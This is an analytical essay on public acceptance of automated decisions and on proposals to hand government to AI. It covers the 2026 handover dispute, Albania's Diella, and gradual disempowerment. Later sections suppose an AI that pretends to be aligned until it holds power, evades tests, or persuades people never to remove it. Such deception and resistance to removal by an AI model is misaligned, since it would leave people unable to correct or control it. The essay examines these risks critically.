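People may say they dislike automated decisions and still put up with them, so it helps to see what they choose when money is at stake. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) had people write job applications and then choose between entering them in a competition for a cash reward and taking a safe payment. Each person made this choice four times, with a human evaluator, with ChatGPT, and with two combinations of them.

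When ChatGPT was the only evaluator, the application rate fell by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 points among men. Combining ChatGPT with a human evaluator also put people off. Women who had avoided competition in an earlier task applied least often, although ChatGPT gave them the best evaluations of any group, so their reluctance probably cost some of them money.

Job applicants sometimes prefer to be interviewed by a machine. When a recruitment firm recently let some applicants choose between a human interviewer and an AI voice agent, 78 per cent chose the AI. Human recruiters still assessed the interviews and decided whom to hire, so choosing the AI did not mean agreeing to be judged by it. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite evidence from technology hiring that the prospect of AI assessment can more than double the share of women among the top applicants, largely because women expect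 it to be less prejudiced.

### Why earlier experiments seem to conflict

Two well-known papers appear to contradict each other. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation", in which people follow the same advice more closely if they think it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

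The experiments put people in different situations. Dietvorst's participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and many had seen the algorithm make mistakes. They usually chose between its forecasts and their own. Logg's participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, with advice from either an algorithm or other people. They mostly had not seen the algorithm fail. Someone could easily trust an untested algorithm more than a stranger and then lose faith in it after a few bad forecasts.

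*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in the subject. An experienced benefits officer might therefore resist a score that a new recruit would follow.

In both sets of experiments, people were deciding how to use advice, and a bad choice had only minor consequences for them. A defendant or job applicant can't ignore a bad prediction and has much more to lose. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports that people are more averse to algorithms when the decision is risky or the task seems subjective.

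The type of task explains much of the remaining disagreement. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a review by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues of 163 studies, covering 93 kinds of decision and more than 82,000 reactions. People preferred AI only if they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need to treat the case as unique. For example, they tended to favour AI for detecting fraud, but not for job interviews or medical diagnoses.

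Whether a case seems unique may depend on who is looking at it. A taxpayer sees fraud detection as sorting through files, but a claimant whose advance is late because a model flagged the request may think someone should have considered their circumstances.

Averaged over many studies, people's aversion to AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found that consumers responded 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI than to the alternative. If responses follow a bell curve, a random response to AI would be more favourable than a random response to the alternative 44 per cent of the time. Zehnle and colleagues describe the resistance as rapidly evolving and often a product of how researchers study it. In three experiments with 841 people, Schaap found little sign that people avoid algorithms by default. Participants weighed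 the benefits against how much control they would keep.

The order of survey questions can change how people judge AI and human decision-makers. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, researchers asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters. People asked about AI first worried more about human recruiters, and people asked about human recruiters first worried less about AI. A survey that asks only about AI leaves people to choose their own comparison, which might be an ideal official or one who was rude to them.

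### Can people be wrong about who has a right to decide?

None of these experiments measures whether a power is rightful. Stone and Mittelstadt object that researchers who study automated decisions, including Waldman and Martin, concentrate on what the public believes. People who believe a power is legitimate believe that it meets some standard. A survey can find that 70 per cent of people approve of a system without showing what standard they had in mind or whether the system meets it. Waldman and Martin partly agree, writing that popular legitimacy should not be the only consideration.

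A survey would still be a convenient test if people judged automated systems reliably, but Stone and Mittelstadt give three reasons to expect them to judge badly.

One reason people accept decisions made by machines is that the systems are embedded in daily life, so people stop questioning them and tend to overlook misconduct. A system may gain even more acceptance if it runs on a platform people already depend on. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults and found that 64 per cent of those who use language models at least weekly do so very often for practical tasks, such as writing text or looking up facts. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may not question a benefits office that uses one too.

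Wuttke and colleagues predict the opposite, a "failure by success" in which early benefits win people over, but wider use then makes them aware of the drawbacks. Their experiment can't show which prediction is right, because it measured reactions to a few paragraphs in a survey that typically took six and a half minutes. Finding out would require following the same people for years.

Another reason is that automated systems seem objective. Waldman and Martin's results offer some support for this. Basing a decision on people's web browsing, rather than on data collected for the purpose, lowered respondents' ratings of human decision-makers by 23 points, but of computers by only 8. Respondents may have thought that computers could make better use of such data, but browsing history is a doubtful basis for a parole decision whoever analyses it. They seem to have been more willing to overlook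 this when a computer did the analysis.

The remaining reason is that many systems are proprietary, and a company can keep its model secret, whereas states have to disclose at least something about how they use their power. In the British experiment, people trusted the government more after reading about AI's benefits, but less if they also read that its workings were opaque. Approval is poor evidence of legitimacy if it depends on people not knowing something so relevant. Compliance is even weaker evidence, since many Australians paid the debts that Robodebt raised even though those debts were unlawful.

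Surveys also tend to sample the general public, few of whom may be subject to the decision. Suppose 5 per cent of adults claim a benefit, and 80 per cent of claimants object to a fraud model that 90 per cent of other adults support. A perfectly representative survey would show 86.5 per cent support.

### What acceptance is good for

Institutions find it hard to work without acceptance, even if acceptance doesn't make their power rightful. An office that refuses 10,000 claims a year can manage if 5 per cent of the refused claimants appeal, but might not if half did. Judges, police and agencies depend especially on acceptance because they can't point to an election victory. Waldman and Martin draw on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people will often comply with a decision that goes against them if they think the process was fair. Other researchers have since found that people also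 think less of a court when they disagree with its rulings.

Political scientists call this willingness to accept defeat "losers' consent". Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a way to increase it. An AI interviewer asked people about their experience of issues such as the minimum wage, and a language model predicted how much each person would support a proposal. In an experiment with 181 people, some could explore a display of these predictions and listen to others describe their experiences. This group rated the process as more legitimate than people who had not seen the display, even though everyone encountered decisions that went against their wishes.

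Someone could use such a display to make people content with a bad decision. But many supporters of democracy also consider hearing from the other side part of a fair process. Acceptance could rise because the procedure is better or because the public relations are more effective, and the ratings alone don't show which.

People who don't accept automated decisions can also force changes. Stone and Mittelstadt mention the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple, and think activists could use similar pressure to get rid of particular automated systems. In August 2020, for example, English pupils protested against exam grades that an algorithm had adjusted, and the government abandoned the grades within days. The pupils got a result much faster than the people who challenged Robodebt in court.

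Some theories make legitimacy depend on the judgment of the people under a power. This is clearest if consent justifies the power, but a defendant does not consent to a risk score just because other people approve of it in a survey. Under theories of public reason, legitimacy depends on what people could reasonably accept, which may differ from what they do accept. A survey can still reveal objections that the designers had not considered, such as the fear of having no way to appeal, but someone then has to decide whether those objections are reasonable.

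Attitudes matter more directly in Cyr's account, where how people regard a decision determines how much it matters who makes it. If people were generally unwilling to let a program decide on parole, that would be a reason not to use one, however accurate it was. General enthusiasm for the program would be less decisive, because a prisoner who wanted a person to decide would still have an objection.

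## Should government itself ever be handed to AI?

Handover means deliberately giving AI systems lasting control over government or over humanity's direction. It goes much further than letting software decide who gets parole, because a parliament can later give that decision back to people. Some people who build AI expect or want a handover, and their views became the subject of a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. They make a reasonable case for giving an AI particular powers that people can take back, but a much weaker one for permanent rule.

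### Albania's AI minister

Albania has already given an AI system a seat in government, at least in name. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that a state agency first built the system, Diella, as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and that the government then made it a minister. Its job from September 2025 was to fight corruption in public procurement, the process by which a state buys goods and services.

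Diella seems to have decided little or nothing since. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has described the use of AI in procurement as still to come. Abc News' *“Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (2026) reports that it will start within the autumn, while *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, gives the target as autumn of the following year. Diella has presented a plan for centralised purchasing in a video message (24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). The prime minister, Edi Rama, has announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella (24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

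ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging by the system's first anniversary. Although software can't take a bribe, the people who build it and write the criteria for tenders can, and they exercise power through it. A human minister who approved a crooked contract could resign or go to prison. If Diella approved one, somebody else would have to answer for it, and appointing it minister doesn't settle who.

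### What handover could mean

In October 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea of handover in "Against Against Handover". According to Michael Parekh's *‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (2026), Alexander separates two views that critics tend to lump together. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first, but think those interests may be served best by having aligned AIs in control. An aligned AI is one whose goals match those of the people it is meant to serve. Alexander rejects the first view and finds the second plausible.

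Alexander treats the state as a service provider. On this view, people already accept machines that take over a service and do it better, and legislators provide a service too, so machines could in principle replace them.

Comparing government to a service provider works well for much of what governments do, such as renewing passports. But legislators also decide which services the state should provide and who should pay for them. A government could automate its services without automating those decisions, just as a restaurant can automate its kitchen and still let customers choose their dishes. An AI might be better than legislators at finding out what the public wants. But customers can leave a bad service provider, so the comparison justifies an AI legislature only while voters can remove it.

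Alexander describes five versions of handover, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Judging by the names, they range from a limited guardian to full rule. A Kemalist AI would presumably let people govern and step in only if they crossed certain lines. Turkey's army long saw this as its role, and removed elected governments that it thought had betrayed Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. President Claude, named after a model from the AI company Anthropic, suggests an AI holding an office, and Parliament of Angels suggests several AIs making laws. Night Watchman presumably refers to the night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else.

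The version called God has no such limits. If people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". They could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026) quotes these lines in *Handing over humanity* and reads Alexander as preferring this version.

Whether anyone can overrule an AI guardian matters more than how much it does, because one with few duties could still hold supreme power. Turkish governments, for example, ran the country from day to day, but the army decided when they had to leave office.

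### The dispute of autumn 2026

Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told an audience at Harvard in October that the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. He called this a "silent consensus" and urged people to reject it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying that people share it because they find it inevitable, not because they agree it is good. He published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

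Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, met the same resignation after moving to San Francisco. Someone building AI at a large company told her that once superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) exists, "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go". She estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety outside the AI companies hold some version of this view, and that it is more common among people in core roles at those companies. Her estimates are impressions from a few weeks of conversations, not survey results.

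On 25 November, the news site Axios reported that the view was common inside Anthropic. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who describe a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Such sources can't establish how many employees think so. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had advocated human control in many public remarks, and that Anthropic trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

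The same article collects what Amodei had said on the record:

- Where lives or safety are at stake, society will want to "turn it over" to AI.
- Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.
- AI systems might come to lead research and give orders to human scientists.
- In one possible future economy, AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward.
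- People will still want to keep control of many things, even if they decide worse than AI would.

Executives at two of Anthropic's rivals had already spoken in favour of human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

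Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He added that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes handing over governance but has a more mixed view of tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more freedom for AI could save many lives. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

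Observers disagree about how to read the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Axios had also mentioned a company slide that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it had full corporate approval. Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

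Other leaders' statements are better evidence of their own views than of Amodei's. His own remarks are consistent with the denial if the cases he would "turn over" are tasks such as driving. The economy he described, in which AI systems distribute resources, is harder to reconcile with it, since much of what governments do is decide who gets what. But he offered that economy as a possibility, not a plan.

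The line between performing tasks and governing is hard to draw. Choosing a target for an autonomous weapon is both a task and an exercise of the state's power to kill. An AI could take on such tasks one after another and end up with most of a government's powers, even if nobody ever proposed putting it in charge.

### Consent and self-determination

Teslo's main complaint is that handover leaves no obvious place for democracy or for the consent of most of humanity. Handover would affect everyone, but the people discussing it are a small group, many of them in one city. Jack Despain Zhou responds by writing "I do not consent" in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), to put a refusal on record.

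Most people were never asked to consent to the governments they have now, as a defender of handover could point out. But people in a democracy can vote their rulers out and change the constitution, and that is in large part why those who lose a vote should accept the result. Suppose 80 per cent of the world's eight billion people voted for permanent handover. The other 1.6 billion would live under a ruler they had rejected, with no later election to win and no other country to move to. People born afterwards would never get a vote. So even a fair referendum could authorize a handover for a limited term much more easily than a permanent one.

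Williams writes that handing government to AI is extremely unpopular with the public. Researchers have mostly asked people about milder proposals, such as using AI in legislatures. Castro mentions recent polls showing substantial concern about AI, but people can worry about data centres or their jobs without having a view on who should govern.

Teslo objects to handing over government even if everything goes well. People would be kept in comfort but would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She thinks this promised utopia looks much closer to a dystopia. On this view, running one's own affairs is part of a good life, so people would lose something important even if they all agreed to the handover and the AI looked after them perfectly.

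Supporters of handover think the benefits justify giving up self-government. According to Mills, they argue that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people ought to use once the evidence shows the cars are safer. A parent whose child is dying may well care more about a cure than about self-government.

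But an AI does not need to govern to find a cure. An elected government could pay for the research and approve the drug, just as it decides whether self-driving cars may use the roads. Society has to choose between saving lives and governing itself only when human control causes deaths, for example because regulators approve drugs too slowly or leaders start wars. Such failures can kill huge numbers of people. Even then, a country could let an AI approve drugs without letting it decide everything else.

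### Can anyone verify that an AI is benevolent?

Alexander's godlike AI takes power only after people have satisfied themselves that it is aligned. Teslo doubts that they could ever determine this.

Testing an AI before giving it power helps show that it is benevolent only if an AI that was pretending would sometimes fail. Suppose people think there is a 90 per cent chance that an AI is benevolent and a 10 per cent chance that it is only pretending until it has power. If a pretender would pass every test, the probability that the AI is benevolent stays at 90 per cent even after a thousand good results. If a pretender would fail 1 per cent of tests, the probability rises to about 96 per cent after the AI passes 100 tests and 99.9 per cent after it passes 500. But a clever pretender has most reason to behave well during tests, and no test can fully reproduce a situation in which the AI actually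 holds power and nobody can remove it.

A tool that calculates drug doses can build up a record while doctors remain free to stop using it, but a permanent handover of government happens only once. Researchers might do better by inspecting how an AI works inside, but they would need to be very sure they had understood what they found.

Zhou goes further and argues that perfect alignment is impossible. He thinks every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, so nobody has a single set of considered wishes that a machine could work out and carry out. He adds that any permanent settlement would create permanent losers who would be right to reject it. As an objection to giving an AI any power at all, this seems too strong, because human officials are not perfectly aligned with the public either, and people deal with that by limiting what officials can do and replacing those who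 do badly. It is a better objection to giving power to an AI that nobody can limit or replace.

### If people cannot take the power back

Whether an AI government is worth the risk can depend almost entirely on whether people can remove it. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it would be good, making each year 1 point better than human government would, and a 10 per cent chance that it would be bad, making each year 10 points worse. If people could dismiss a bad one after a year, the expected gain over 50 years would be

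0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 10 = 44 points

If they could never dismiss it, the expected result would be a loss:

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 10 × 50 = −5 points

To break even on a permanent handover, people would need to be about 91 per cent sure that the AI was good. If a bad AI made each year 1,000 points worse, they would need to be about 99.9 per cent sure. If a bad AI would kill or enslave everyone, they would need to be far more certain still, and such certainty is hard to get because testing is difficult.

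Even if a constitution let people dismiss an AI government, they might be unable to do it. After 30 years, no official might remember how to collect taxes or run a hospital, and switching off the AI could cut the electricity. An AI that controlled most of what people read could also persuade them never to try. A country that wanted to remain able to remove the AI would have to limit its term, keep people in practice at governing, and leave some essential services outside its control. Each precaution would give up some of the benefit of having a better ruler.

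### Are the alternatives worse?

Mowshowitz argues that every alternative to handover that people have suggested, except not building superintelligence, either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. He doesn't defend handover as a good outcome, and he thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that it is deeply unwanted but can offer only vague talk of doing something democratic.

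Mowshowitz discusses one alternative from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them from reaching the level at which they could endanger the world. Barak accepts that this will fail on the current path. Mowshowitz adds that even on a better path, the plan would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

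This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on the list of alternatives being complete. Mowshowitz says it would be really good for someone to come up with a better plan, so he seems not to regard the list as complete. The argument also leaves open the one alternative he thinks would work, which is not building superintelligence. If that is the alternative to handover, the difficulty of stopping AI companies becomes part of the case for handover, and a company that calls handover unavoidable while racing to build superintelligence is helping to make it unavoidable.

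Necessity can also justify temporary power without justifying a right to rule. A passenger may take the wheel when the driver faints, but should give it back when the driver recovers. If a misaligned AI were about to seize power, people might be justified in giving an aligned one emergency powers to stop it. They would need another reason to let it keep those powers once the danger had passed.

### Losing control without deciding to

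People could also lose control without choosing a handover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to run them. Employers need workers, who are also customers. Governments have a reason to listen to people because they need them to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve human interests weakens. A state that collected most of its revenue from AI companies could neglect its citizens and still fund itself, much as some states that depend on oil revenue do now.

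Competition could shift decisions from people to AI even if no AI seeks power and nobody wants the shift. Suppose half of an economy consists of companies that let AI make their decisions and grow by 20 per cent a year. The other half consists of companies that insist on human approval, which slows their growth to 15 per cent. After 20 years, the companies run by AI make up 70 per cent of the economy, and after 50 years, 89 per cent, even though no company has changed its policy. The same could happen among countries, where the slower ones might also have to worry about losing a war.

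An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon describes a similar pressure in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Roon says it is easy to oppose handing over control in principle, but that organisations end up hastening it, whatever their original goal. AI companies may be the first to feel this. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code in September, and that this speeds up development of the next model. People who no longer write code may find it harder to check what they have approved, although writing code is different from deciding what to build.

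Growth rates may not keep differing for 50 years, and governments can change them. A law requiring human approval everywhere would remove the advantage of skipping it, at least within one country. People can also still vote even if employers no longer need their work. Kulveit and colleagues fear that as one of these influences weakens, the others will too. For example, companies that gain economic power can use it to lobby against such a law.

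If they are right, keeping people in charge takes more than refusing to vote for a handover. A country would also have to notice when people were losing control. The research organisation Apollo Research, as Mowshowitz mentions, has called for governments to get reports on how much of AI companies' development work is automated. A parliament could ask its own departments for something similar, such as the share of decisions that officials would still know how to make themselves.

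### Would a far better ruler have a right to rule?

People often object to rule by experts because experts disagree with one another, know little outside their own field and may share a bias. A superintelligence might have none of these faults. If it had been right for decades, its record would also answer much of Estlund's worry about hidden bias on questions of fact, though not on questions of value.

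Raz's theory is the most favourable to an AI ruler, since it bases authority on helping people act on reasons they already have. An AI that did this better than anyone else in every field could have wider authority than any state. But Raz makes an exception for choices that are more important to make for oneself than to get right. Amodei relies on the same idea when he remarks that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions. How a society should live is a good candidate for such a choice, though its members may disagree about how much bad government they would accept to make it themselves.

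The objection that knowing best qualifies someone to advise but not to command also still holds. A better adviser has less need to command, because sensible people will usually take its advice. When people ignore it and harm others, an elected legislature could require them to comply. But a superb adviser might be able to talk people into anything. They would then keep the formal power to decide while the AI in effect decided for them, so they would need ways to check its advice, such as asking rival systems.

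If self-determination is as valuable as Teslo thinks, a perfectly benevolent AI would presumably value it too, and might leave people in charge even if given control. Zhou half hopes for this, writing that if powerful men hand a machine the pen that writes humanity's story, the machine may "hand the pen right back". But people would then govern themselves only because the AI allowed it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that someone with a kind master is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. If the AI gave up its power to interfere, people would be free in Pettit's sense, but that would undo the handover.
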